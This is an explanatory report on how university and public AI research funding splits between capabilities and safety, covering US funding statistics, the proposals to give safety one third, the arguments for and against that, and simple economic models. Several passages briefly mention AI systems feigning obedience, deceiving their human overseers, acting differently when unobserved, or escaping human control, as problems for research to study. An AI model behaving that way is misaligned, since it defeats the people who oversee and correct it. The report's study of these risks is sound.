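# How universities and public funders divide AI research money between capabilities and safety

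## How university AI research is paid for, and what counts as safety

Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) research at universities and public research institutes aims to make AI systems better at their tasks, and much of the rest uses existing AI methods to answer questions in other fields, such as medicine or climate science. A smaller part aims to make the systems safe, which can mean reliable in unfamiliar conditions, open to inspection, or unlikely to cause serious harm. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how large the safety part should be, and some have proposed at least a third of research budgets. They also lack a firm figure for its current size, because almost no university publishes the split. Every available figure is an estimate that depends on what the estimator counted as safety and what total they divided it by.

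### Who chooses the topics

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal statistics office, surveys universities every year about the research spending they account for separately and publishes detailed figures on who pays for it. According to its *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, universities spent $3.956 billion on computer and information sciences research in fiscal year 2024.

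| Source of money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,597m | 66% |
| Universities' own funds | $857m | 22% |
| Business | $188m | 5% |
| Nonprofit organisations | $110m | 3% |
| State and local government | $96m | 2% |
| All other sources | $108m | 3% |

The survey has no separate category for AI, so these sums include every other branch of computing and leave out AI work that universities record under engineering or medicine. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts US government funding for academic AI research at $1.5 billion in 2021.

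Federal agencies are by far the largest funders. They pay for 55% of university research as a whole, according to NCSES, and a higher share of computing research. An agency usually starts by issuing a call for proposals that names a field and sometimes a problem. Researchers submit proposals, a panel of other researchers ranks them, and the agency funds those near the top. A narrow call largely determines the topic in advance. In March 2026, for example, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science, according to Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Most of that money will probably go to applications of AI. A broad call leaves the choice of topic to the researchers and the panel.

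Broad funding calls seem to matter more for safety research than dedicated programmes do. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, examined AI grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university computing research. It found that NSF spends about $20 million a year on programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, or about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million it spends on all AI research. Safety research also received money from the rest of the budget, but mostly because researchers proposed it to general programmes and reviewers ranked it well.

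NSF is also only one of the agencies that fund university computing research. In NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, the Department of Defense provided the most money for computing, $1,151 million, ahead of NSF with $910 million and the Department of Health and Human Services with $214 million. NSF paid for 23% of university computing research that year. NSF grants are easy to study because NSF keeps a searchable public database of them, but an estimate based on them leaves most of the money unexamined.

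Philanthropies, by contrast, can choose to fund work on a single problem. Nonprofit money was only 3% of the computing total, so a $10 million gift would barely change that total, but it could be a large share of the funding for a small field.

How much companies appear to fund depends heavily on the measure. Business paid 5% of the dollars in the NCSES survey. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements of papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and found company funding in 10% of them and public or nonprofit funding in 51%. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Among papers that named a type of funder, 85.5% named a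 government, 29.3% a company and 10.3% a foundation; some named more than one. The 29.3% is a poor guide to universities, because only about 15% of the papers gave this information and some of those came from company laboratories.

Companies also give computing time, hardware and the labour of co-authors, which a survey of research spending can easily miss. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) linked funding to the use of foundation models in 104,226 scientific papers. Papers with private funding, which here includes philanthropic funding, were more likely to extend a model by retraining it or building on it. Public funding was more associated with using models unmodified, and with models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Cloud credits from companies were associated with closed models. These associations may not be causal, since funding was not assigned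 at random, and 48% of the papers had no identifiable funder. They still suggest that the source of support affects the kind of work as well as its amount.

Universities' own money makes up 22% of the computing total, but universities don't freely choose how to spend all of it. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds* breaks down this kind of spending for all fields together. Of $30.2 billion, universities spent $21.3 billion on research they chose to finance, $7.1 billion on overheads that outside funders did not reimburse, and $1.9 billion on their contributions to shared projects. If computing has the same mix, universities freely directed about $600 million of computing research, or 15% of the computing total.

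That money pays for posts, laboratories and computers, and its effects can last. A permanent chair in computer vision, for example, commits a department to the subject for decades. But a university may well follow outside funders even when it spends this money. Allen and Taufer suggest that universities may concentrate hiring, infrastructure and graduate courses where external money appears to be available. They offer this as a concern to investigate and do not measure how often it happens.

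Individual researchers make the remaining choice of what to propose. In fiscal year 2025, NSF's total funding held steady, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants and funded 19% of proposals, down from 26%. Allen and Taufer argue that where promotion depends on winning grants, faculty may reasonably pursue fundable work over the work they consider most important.

The division of a university's AI research money between capabilities and safety is mostly the sum of separate decisions by funding agencies, review panels and the university's own professors. Calculating the split would require collecting the awards held by every AI researcher on campus and sorting them one at a time. Universities do make some direct decisions, such as founding a safety centre or reserving a post for the subject, but these cover a small part of the money, which limits how far a university can change its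 split on its own.

### Capabilities, applications and two senses of safety

The Federation of American Scientists sorted grants by their main aim, and its categories serve well for the whole subject.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general. The Federation's example is developing a new model that gets the best score yet on a computer vision test. Applications research applies existing methods to a question in another field, as when a climatologist uses machine learning on rainfall and temperature records to test a hypothesis.

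Safety research in the narrow sense aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), methods of human oversight, and tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, a project might check whether a language model behaves differently when its instructions imply that nobody will review its output.

Safety research in the broad sense also includes four larger areas that funders often group as "trustworthy AI": robustness (reliable behaviour under unfamiliar or hostile inputs), interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), fairness and privacy. For example, a project to find out which features of a résumé raise its score in an automated hiring system is safety research only in the broad sense.

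The broad sense of AI safety has no agreed boundary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends with analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote its own definition. It counts research on making AI systems do their jobs reliably in everyday use while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes work on robustness, bias, alignment, explaining a model's decisions, and how AI systems coordinate with people. ETO excludes most work on privacy, although the Federation of American Scientists counts privacy as one of its four areas of trustworthy AI. ETO also excludes research agendas and most public policy research, and it asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

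The Federation groups narrow safety research with ordinary robustness research, so its categories do not show what share goes to narrow safety research alone. It also counts general resources, such as university computing clusters, as capabilities, although safety researchers may use them too. Many projects have more than one aim, so any classification is partly a matter of judgement.

### One portfolio, several shares

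The amount of spending that counts as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a university spends $100 million on AI research in a year: $55 million on capabilities, $30 million on applications, $3 million on narrow safety research, and $12 million on work that is safety research only in the broad sense. Its safety spending is then $3 million under the narrow definition and $15 million under the broad one, which includes the narrow research.

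| What counts as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, $3m | All AI research, $100m | 3% |
| Broad, $15m | All AI research, $100m | 15% |
| Narrow, $3m | Narrow safety plus capabilities, $58m | 5% |
| Broad, $15m | Broad safety plus capabilities, $70m | 21% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same spending. A critic could report that the university gives 3% to safety, and the university's press office could answer with 21%. Leaving the $30 million of applications out of the total accounts for the whole rise from 15% to 21%. There is a case for leaving it out, since a climatologist's use of existing tools does little to advance AI itself, but readers need to know that it was excluded.

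Smaller decisions also change the shares. If $4 million of the broad-only money pays for privacy research, a count that excludes it, as ETO's does, would lower the broad share from 15% to about 11%. If $10 million of the capabilities money pays for a shared computing cluster, and the accountant removes it from the total, the broad share rises from 15% to nearly 17%.

A university could meet a target under one definition and miss it under another. To bring safety to one third of the $100 million, this university would have to move about $18 million into it under the broad definition and about $30 million under the narrow one.

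### Why universities matter when companies have the computers

Companies hold most of the resources for building advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

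The gap between single institutions is wider still. Computing power is commonly measured in H100s, a model of Nvidia GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI models. Klyman and colleagues list some of the largest university purchases of 2023 and 2024: 600 H100s for the University of Texas at Austin, 384 for Harvard and 300 for Princeton. Epoch AI estimates that one company laboratory, Google DeepMind, had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. The university figures are older, and universities have probably bought more since, but a tenfold increase would still leave each with less than 1% of DeepMind's estimated total. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

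There is a similar gap in the output of finished systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Epoch AI's list of models notable for leading performance, historical importance or heavy citation. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues counted 15 from universities and 51 from industry.

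Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, which excluded publications whose authors' affiliations were unknown. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one in industry. Much of this research needs only modest equipment. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and only studies of pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model, used significantly more than others. The shortage of computing therefore rules out some projects, especially those that require training a very large model, but universities can still do much other research.

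Universities also train the people companies hire. Klyman and colleagues report that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in the private sector in 2020, whereas in 2011 equal shares went to industry and academia. A doctoral student who spends five years on oversight methods can take that knowledge to a company, so a university's mix of topics may affect company research a few years later. Nobody in this literature has measured how strong the effect is.

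The other reason is independence. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, all but a few of them by companies, and outsiders then have trouble checking what a developer claims about safety. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities cannot compete with company laboratories at the frontier and should concentrate on judging, reproducing and contesting results. A professor can publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, while the developer's own employees may find that harder.

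This independence has limits. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Researchers also depend on a company when they can reach its model only through its interface. Public computing would ease this dependence. NSF has begun to build a permanent version of its national AI research resource, and in September 2026 it awarded $35 million for an operations centre. The resource's pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

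### What the different kinds of evidence measure

Some of the evidence on the safety share comes from funding records. Samples of public grants show what agencies paid for, as far as titles and abstracts describe it. Published budgets show what funders, universities and institutes committed to a programme, usually under the funder's own label. Records of past programmes that reserved money for safety, or that had several funders, can show whether this changed the amount of research or only what it was called.

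A field's share of publications can differ widely from its share of funding. Suppose that each paper in the invented portfolio costs $1 million, except in narrow safety research, where each costs $250,000. With 3% of the money, narrow safety then produces 12 of the university's 109 papers, or 11%.

Benchmark studies measure whether models' scores on safety tests rise with their scores on general ability. The results bear on whether "safety" and "capabilities" can be treated as separate categories. Surveys of AI researchers record opinions about how much priority safety should have, which respondents can form without knowing what anyone spends. Economic models use assumptions about risk and the returns to research to calculate how much a society should spend on safety. Their results can be compared with the actual share only after somebody has estimated that share from grants, budgets or papers.

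## Arguments for and against a fixed share for safety

The best-known proposal for a fixed share came in October 2023 from 24 researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use", an amount the paper described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". *Science* published a later version with 25 authors in May 2024. In the University of Oxford's press release for that version, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Gillian Hadfield repeated the request and said that a third "should be the minimum".

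The proposal would affect universities mainly through their funders, since it sets no rule for universities themselves. NSF spends nearly $800 million a year on AI research. If it adopted the proposal, about $265 million of that would have to go to safety. Professors would then see more calls for safety proposals and fewer for other AI research.

A university could also adopt the rule voluntarily, but would struggle to meet it alone. Universities freely direct only about 15% of the money behind their computing research, or $15 million of the hypothetical $100 million portfolio. Even if the university moved all of that money from other work to safety, safety spending in the broad sense would rise from $15 million to $30 million, which is still less than a third of the portfolio.

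### What the proposals ask for

A third of a budget for safety can be comparable to what capabilities research receives if much of the rest goes to applications. The table applies several rules to the invented portfolio, counting safety in the broad sense and holding applications at $30 million.

| Rule | Safety | Capabilities | Safety dollars per capabilities dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (current spending) | $15m | $55m | 0.27 |
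| One third of all AI research | $33.3m | $36.7m | 0.91 |
| Equal spending | $35m | $35m | 1.00 |
| One third of the total without applications | $23.3m | $46.7m | 0.50 |

The one-third rule and the equal-spending rule give almost the same result when the total budget includes applications. When the total excludes applications, safety gets only half as much as capabilities under the one-third rule. Bengio and colleagues do not define "AI R&D budget", so a funder could choose either reading.

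The definition of safety matters as much. Their research agenda includes robustness and interpretability, and "ethical use" presumably covers fairness, so they seem to define safety broadly. Reserving a third for narrow safety research would be far more demanding. If the university maintained its spending on applications and its $12 million of other trustworthy-AI work, capabilities research would fall to about $25 million, less than the $33 million for narrow safety.

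A week after the 2023 paper appeared, 19 participants in the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held near Oxford, released a similar statement. Most were scientists from China, North America and Europe. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduces the text. The signatories asked leading AI developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" on safety. They asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

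These signatories came closer to a rule about universities, since they named academic research, but their last phrase is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. An agency could take it to mean a third of all its AI research money, or a third of what it gives to universities and non-profits. The difference would be small for NSF, which mostly funds universities, but could be large for the Department of Defense, which also pays contractors and runs its own laboratories. ETO, whose archive of AI policy documents includes IDAIS (2023), classes the statement as applying mainly to government.

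Six people signed both documents, including Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, so the two endorsements of the figure are not independent. Neither the 2023 paper nor the statement shows how the figure was calculated.

Bengio and Hinton had earlier asked for more. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, reported that both men had argued for a ratio as high as one to one, but quoted neither of them. Hinton tweeted in May 2023 that AI development should continue but with "comparable resources" for making it safe (quoted in Fortune, 2023). "Comparable" is looser than "equal", so the tweet alone is not a proposal for equal spending.

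Hinton's later figures concerned computing power. In June 2024 BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he thought companies should use 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control. In April 2025 he told CBS News that AI companies should give safety research "like a third" of their computing power. CBS News asked the laboratories what share they actually gave, and none provided a number. In the same interview, Hinton said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected (Nolan, 2025).

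A rule reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety would be odd for universities. Much of their research needs only a few GPUs, so a university could spend a third of its money on safety while safety projects used a far smaller share of its computing time.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, proposes that AI capability and safety should improve at the same rate, with some room for deviation. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, development would follow a 45-degree line. Systems that are very capable but not very safe fall beyond a "red line", where the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible. An earlier "yellow line" marks the point at which developers would need stricter tests and safeguards. The paper offers this target for results as a guide to AI development as a whole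 and does not propose a budget share for safety.

Equal progress in safety and capabilities may require unequal spending. If a dollar of safety research bought half as much progress as a dollar of capabilities research, the university would have to spend about $47 million of its $70 million on safety and $23 million on capabilities to keep the two level. If a safety dollar bought twice as much progress, the two amounts would swap.

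The calculation also needs a common unit of progress, which Yang and colleagues do not provide. They define five levels of trustworthiness, from reliable perception to reliable collaboration with people and other AI systems, but they do not say how much extra capability should go with each level. Two people could therefore draw the 45-degree line in different places and disagree about whether safety is behind.

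### From neglect to a third

The main argument in the 2023 paper is that society neglects safety research. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and funders put far more resources into making AI systems powerful than into making them safe.
2. AI systems may outperform people at many critical tasks within this decade or the next.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, or how to test their safety properly.
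4. Companies and funders should therefore move a much larger part of their money to safety.

To support the first premise, the University of Oxford's press release cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It also compares the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Both are oversight bodies, so the comparison is weak evidence for how to divide research money.

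The argument supports spending more on safety, but it does not show that the share should be one third. The best share depends on how likely serious harm is and how much each additional dollar of research would reduce that risk, and economists have to assume values for both in their models.

Proponents can reply that they are asking for a minimum. Someone who thinks the best share is 35% and someone who thinks it is 60% can both support a floor of one third. A number is also easier to enforce than a request for "more", since a funder that went from 2% to 4% could claim to have doubled its commitment. But a floor does harm if the best share is below it. If the best share for the invented university were its current 15%, the rule would take about $18 million away from better uses.

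A fixed share also ties a public funder's safety research to the size of its own AI budget, although most of the risk that Bengio and colleagues describe comes from companies' systems. If Congress halved NSF's AI budget, NSF could halve its safety research too and still follow the rule, even though the companies' models would be no less dangerous. A target in dollars, or one that rose with the industry's spending, would fit the argument better. A share's main advantages are that it is simple to state and that funders of any size can use it.

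### Who should pay for safety research

Both the IDAIS signatories and Yang and colleagues call AI safety a global public good, something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. If a company finds a reliable way to detect deception in a language model and publishes it, its competitors and their customers benefit too, but the company bears the whole cost. It may also fall behind its competitors while it does the work. Companies therefore have reason to spend less on safety than would be best for everyone, and on this argument governments should make up the difference.

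Bengio and colleagues compare companies that cut corners on safety to manufacturers that save money by releasing waste into rivers. Hinton has little faith that individual companies will choose safety over profit, according to BNN Bloomberg, and wants governments to intervene.

The public-good argument applies more to some safety research than to the rest. A company loses customers if its chatbot is unreliable, so it has reason to pay for much of the work that would fix this. Chesterman and Loy cite evidence that companies focus their research on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and do less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. A public funder persuaded by the argument would look for work that companies leave undone, including independent checks of their results. A fixed share gives the funder no particular reason to do so, because any safety project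 counts towards the target.

Openly published capabilities research is also a public good. Companies can use a university's new training method without having paid for it, which is a standard reason for governments to fund basic research. Proponents of moving public money from capabilities to safety must therefore argue either that safety research has larger benefits or that capabilities research does harm as well as good.

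Not all of them want to move money in this way. Frank Hutter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, says in the University of Oxford's press release that "we need more research on AI, not less". He asks for more public funding for trustworthy AI at universities and wants research on less capable open-source systems to stay easy to get into. Adding money costs more than moving it. The invented university could raise safety's share to a third by moving about $18 million. Doing so with only new money, without cutting other projects, would take $27.5 million because the total would grow too. Raising safety spending to match capabilities spending with new money would take $40 million.

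University capabilities research may also be too small to be the main source of danger. Chesterman and Loy note that in 2021 Google spent as much on DeepMind as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. If a fixed share is meant to slow the development of the most advanced systems, cutting university capabilities research would achieve very little. Bengio and colleagues seem to accept this, since they want governments to watch a small number of the most powerful systems most closely and to spare academic research on small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy.

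A small budget can still have large effects. Chesterman and Loy note that the intellectual foundations of generative AI first appeared in universities. But it would be hard to predict which grants will have such effects, and a rule that cut capabilities research in general would mostly take money from projects that never have them.

The objection that most of the risk comes from companies applies most strongly to the equal-spending rule. That rule makes sense if each dollar of capabilities research creates a risk that a dollar of safety research should offset. If the objection is right, a university has little reason to match its safety spending to its own capabilities spending. The case for more safety research at universities then depends on what that research would find, and the money could just as well come from applications or from a larger budget.

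If companies' incentives are the problem, governments can also change those incentives. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposes a voluntary tax incentive for research on AI security and responsibility. Companies would decide how much research to do, so no agency would have to choose a share. But the government might pay for work that companies would have done anyway, and universities would benefit only if companies commissioned research from them.

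### Starting early, and finding enough researchers

Some safety problems may get worse as AI systems improve. Bengio and colleagues give the example of oversight: developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and a more capable model may become better at producing false answers that convince them. Larger models and more computing power would not solve such a problem by themselves. If research on it takes years, and very powerful systems may arrive within this decade or the next, funders have to pay for the research well before the harm appears.

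Yang and colleagues make the related complaint that developers mostly add safety measures after they have built a model and found its weaknesses, and that these measures often work for only one kind of system. A defence for image recognition, for example, is hard to adapt to speech or language. On this view the field needs general methods, which are likely to take longer to develop than individual fixes.

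The argument is persuasive, but it covers only some problems. Bengio and colleagues say that "some" challenges are unlikely to disappear as systems become more capable. If others do disappear, early spending on them may be wasted, and the argument gives no reason to count that spending towards a target.

Some research may also go better later. Hinton, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, thinks it would be wise to run many experiments on AI while it is "slightly less smart than us". In 2023 Bengio and colleagues listed failures that researchers had seen only in theoretical models, such as a system that learns to feign obedience. Researchers can study such a failure directly only when a system is capable enough to show it. A funder with a fixed yearly share would therefore do well to let unspent money carry over to pay for such experiments when they become possible.

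Carrying money over would also help if there were too few qualified researchers to spend it well. The shortage is likely to be much worse for narrow safety research. To reach a third of the portfolio in eight years, broad safety research would have to grow from $15 million to about $33 million, or 10 to 11% a year, which existing research groups could probably manage. Narrow safety research would have to grow from $3 million to $33 million, or about 35% a year. A doctorate often takes about five years, so the first students to start under the rule would finish more than halfway through the eight years.

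More money would partly ease the shortage of safety researchers by paying for doctoral places and allowing researchers from neighbouring fields to move into safety. Dawn Song, for example, signed both the 2023 paper and the IDAIS statement, and is best known for her work on AI security and privacy. Waiting for more researchers before offering the money would probably fail, because few students train for a field that has few jobs. But a funder that raised the share much faster than the field could grow would have to accept weak proposals or other work relabelled as safety. The shortage is therefore a better reason to phase in a share over several years than to reject one.

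### Independence, peer review and academic freedom

Universities train new researchers and are independent of developers, which are both reasons to spend safety money there. If the public needs someone other than the developer to check safety claims, governments should pay for research outside companies.

Chesterman and Loy (2026) say that universities should pursue questions that are too speculative or too long-term to interest shareholders. They also call universities the obvious hosts for any public body that evaluates the foundation models used in science. They suggest that groups of universities pool their computers, data and expertise for work that needs more computing power than one university has.

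One argument against applying a fixed share campus by campus is that it could spread the money too thinly. If 50 universities each had to spend another $500,000 on safety, they might start 50 small projects. The same $25 million in one place could pay for a shared laboratory with enough computing power to test large models. A share set by a national funder would allow the money to be pooled in this way.

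A reserved share would also change which proposals win. Suppose an agency receives 100 proposals of equal cost, ten of them on safety, and can fund 19, roughly matching NSF's recent success rate. Reviewers place two safety proposals in the top 19. To give at least a third of the money to safety, the agency must fund seven, so it replaces five of the other proposals in the top 19 with safety proposals that reviewers ranked lower.

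Whether funding lower-ranked safety proposals is a loss depends on what the rankings measure. Reviewers mainly judge the scientific merit of each proposal, and they may give low marks to work on a problem that has no agreed methods yet. Agencies already divide money between subjects whenever they issue a call for proposals on a narrow topic. A set-aside for safety would work similarly, like the money reserved for ethical and social research in genomics. Safety proposals would compete with one another, and reviewers could still reject weak ones.

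The size of the fixed share matters more than whether there is one. In the example, the agency funds 70% of the safety proposals and 13% of the others. Many more researchers would apply for safety money at that success rate. Some would bring good new ideas, and others would only retitle their proposals. If the agency received 40 safety proposals, the success rate for safety would fall to about 18%, and reviewers could be selective again.

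Another concern is academic freedom. A funder that offers money for safety research leaves professors free to seek money for other work, although they may find less of it. A university that ordered its departments to spend a third of their AI money on safety would interfere much more directly in what professors study, but none of the proposals includes such a requirement.

Even a rule for funders could give governments more influence over universities. Chesterman and Loy say recent US experience shows how a government can use research funding to enforce ideological compliance, and they warn that other governments may do the same. They do not discuss safety shares, but if a third of AI funding depended on an official definition of safety, a government could, for example, remove fairness from that definition, and many research groups would lose their eligibility at once. Funders could reduce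 this risk by letting a committee of researchers write the definition.

Universities' own incentives could also weaken the effect of the money. Chesterman and Loy argue that university rankings reward quantity over quality and strengthen the existing pressure to publish. A professor with a safety grant may prefer a project sure to produce several papers, such as another benchmark, to a slow attempt at a problem nobody knows how to approach. A university could then meet its target without working on the most important problems.

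The same pressure affects capabilities research, so it is no reason to keep the money there, but it does mean that extra safety spending would buy less than its size suggests. Chesterman and Loy propose changing hiring and promotion to reward replication and substantive contributions. Funders could also favour specific projects over permanent chairs, since they can judge a project when its grant comes up for renewal, while the holder of a chair may go back to earlier interests.

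### Which harms should count

Funders who agree to spend a third of their AI research money on safety may still disagree about which work to fund. Lovely, a journalist who interviewed Bengio, describes critics who think that arguments about existential risk exaggerate what AI systems can do and distract from the harms these systems already cause. Lovely also says that many people who work on existential risk give little attention to those harms. Bengio has worked on both existential risk and existing harms, and calls the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

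The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* likewise calls for work on both immediate effects and existential risk, and for the humanities and social sciences to take part. If funders agreed, some of the safety share would go to lawyers, historians and sociologists. The IDAIS signatories would probably accept that, since they ask for governance research too. However, ETO's definition of safety research excludes most public policy research.

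Bengio and colleagues write that present and future risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions. Interpretability is a plausible example, since a method that shows which features of a résumé raise its score in a hiring system might also help researchers find out whether a model is hiding its aims. Other work serves only one purpose. An audit of the hiring system, for example, would not show whether a language model can help build a biological weapon.

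Even when the concerns are compatible, money spent on one is not available for another. The invented university could meet the one-third share proposed by Bengio and colleagues by putting the whole additional $18 million into fairness and privacy, while narrow safety research still received $3 million. A funder worried mainly about extreme risks would have gained almost nothing. Hinton's proposed 20 to 30 per cent of computing power avoids this problem because it covers only research on loss of control, but it offers little to people concerned mainly with present harm.

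A funder could instead set two floors, for example 20% for safety in the broad sense, including at least 5% for narrow safety research. The invented university would then have to spend another $5 million on safety, at least $2 million of it on narrow research. The funder would have to define and check two categories, and the boundary between them would cause new disputes.

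## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

Economists consider any budget best divided when the last dollar spent on each use does equal good. If a university's last dollar of safety research does more good than its last dollar of capabilities research, it should move money to safety until the two are equal. Moving money narrows the gap because each further dollar usually does a little less good than the one before, as the best projects are funded first.

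Under this rule, funders compare what the last dollar spent in each field achieves and ignore the totals. Capabilities research may have done far more good than safety research so far, but the next dollar might still do more good in safety. The reverse is also possible. A field can be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case more money would achieve little. The argument from neglect, that funders should spend more on safety because they spend little on it now, is therefore incomplete without evidence that more money would lead to progress.

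An invented example, which comes from no published model, shows what a fixed share assumes. A university divides a fixed budget between safety research, S, and capabilities research, C, and the value of the result is

a·ln(S) + b·ln(C)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive numbers for how much each kind of research matters. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, since every doubling of a field's money adds the same value. One more dollar of safety research adds a/S, and one more dollar of capabilities research adds b/C. Setting these equal gives the best safety share:

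S/(S + C) = a/(a + b)

Spending one third on safety is therefore right only if b = 2a, meaning that 1% more capabilities research is worth twice as much as 1% more safety research. The equal-spending rule is right only if a = b. The university with $15 million of broad safety research and $55 million of capabilities research spends as if b were 3.7 times a. Anyone who defends a particular share makes a claim about the ratio of b to a, usually without stating it.

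For convenience, the formula assumes that the benefit from each field grows with the logarithm of its funding. This makes the first dollar in each field very valuable, so both fields always get some money, and the best split is the same whether the budget is $7 million or $7 billion. Other curves would give different answers. The example also assumes that capabilities research is beneficial. A funder who thought it did more harm than good would give it no money.

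### Adding what companies spend

Company spending changes the answer dramatically. Suppose that companies spend $10 billion on capabilities research and $500 million on safety research (both figures invented), and that university research simply adds to theirs. The university has $70 million to divide, and b is still 2a. In millions of dollars, the value is now

a·ln(S + 500) + 2a·ln(C + 10,000)

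If the university puts all $70 million into safety, one more dollar still adds a/570 if spent on safety and a/5,000 if spent on capabilities, so the safety dollar does almost nine times as much good. The university should therefore spend all $70 million on safety, even though the best safety share for companies and universities together is one third.

In this example, a university with a small budget should nearly always spend all of it on either safety or capabilities. If companies spend $10 billion on capabilities research, the university should split its money only when they spend between about $4.93 billion and $5.04 billion on safety. If they spend less than that, it should fund only safety, and if they spend more, only capabilities.

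There is little public information about how companies divide their research between capabilities and safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. If that share held for money and for the whole industry, companies would be spending nearly 16 times as much on capabilities as on safety. A small university should then fund only safety, unless b is more than about 16 times a. The estimate is weak evidence because it covers one week at one company and relies on best-effort labels, but the gap between capabilities and safety is wide.

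An obvious objection is that university capabilities research differs from company research, since professors can pursue ideas that have no product in view. If companies would never do this work, their $10 billion is no substitute for it, and university capabilities research needs its own term, c·ln(C). If university safety research can still be swapped for the companies' $500 million of safety research, the university should now put all $70 million into capabilities whenever c is more than 0.14 times a, the opposite of the earlier result for the same budget.

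University safety research may also be hard to replace, since a company cannot provide an independent check on itself. If university capabilities research and safety research are both hard to replace, each gets its own term in the model, and the best share is again a/(a + b), with a and b now describing only university work.

How universities and companies should divide the work therefore depends on which university projects companies would not do anyway, and this probably varies within both capabilities and safety research. In capabilities, developing a slightly better recipe for training language models is close to what companies already do, but developing a theory of why training works is not. In safety, a small improvement to a chatbot's refusals is easy to replace, but an outside audit of a developer's safety claims is not. A university could improve its portfolio by dropping replaceable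 projects in both categories, whether this raised or lowered the share it spends on safety.

Company spending may also respond to public spending. If companies cut their own safety research by 50 cents for each dollar that universities add, total spending on safety research rises by only 50 cents. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the risk depends partly on how market structure and institutions lead firms to divide resources between speed and safety. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reports their finding that a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed when an industry is more fragmented. More competition would thus strengthen the case for safety research at universities.

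### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should give up to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He takes the development of AI as given, so he weighs safety spending against ordinary consumption rather than against capabilities research.

In the model, a typical person lives through a first period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. Spending during the period lowers the probability of extinction but leaves less to consume. The person should spend until the last dollar's reduction in risk is worth as much as the consumption it replaces. Jones rearranges this condition into

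s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The three factors on the right are:

- η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- δ, the risk itself
- v, the value of a person's remaining life, as a multiple of a year's consumption

US agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Average consumption was about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. For the other two factors, Jones uses values he considers cautious, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, which makes the right side 1.8%. The result is this high mainly because the value of life is high. That value implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of US GDP per head, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

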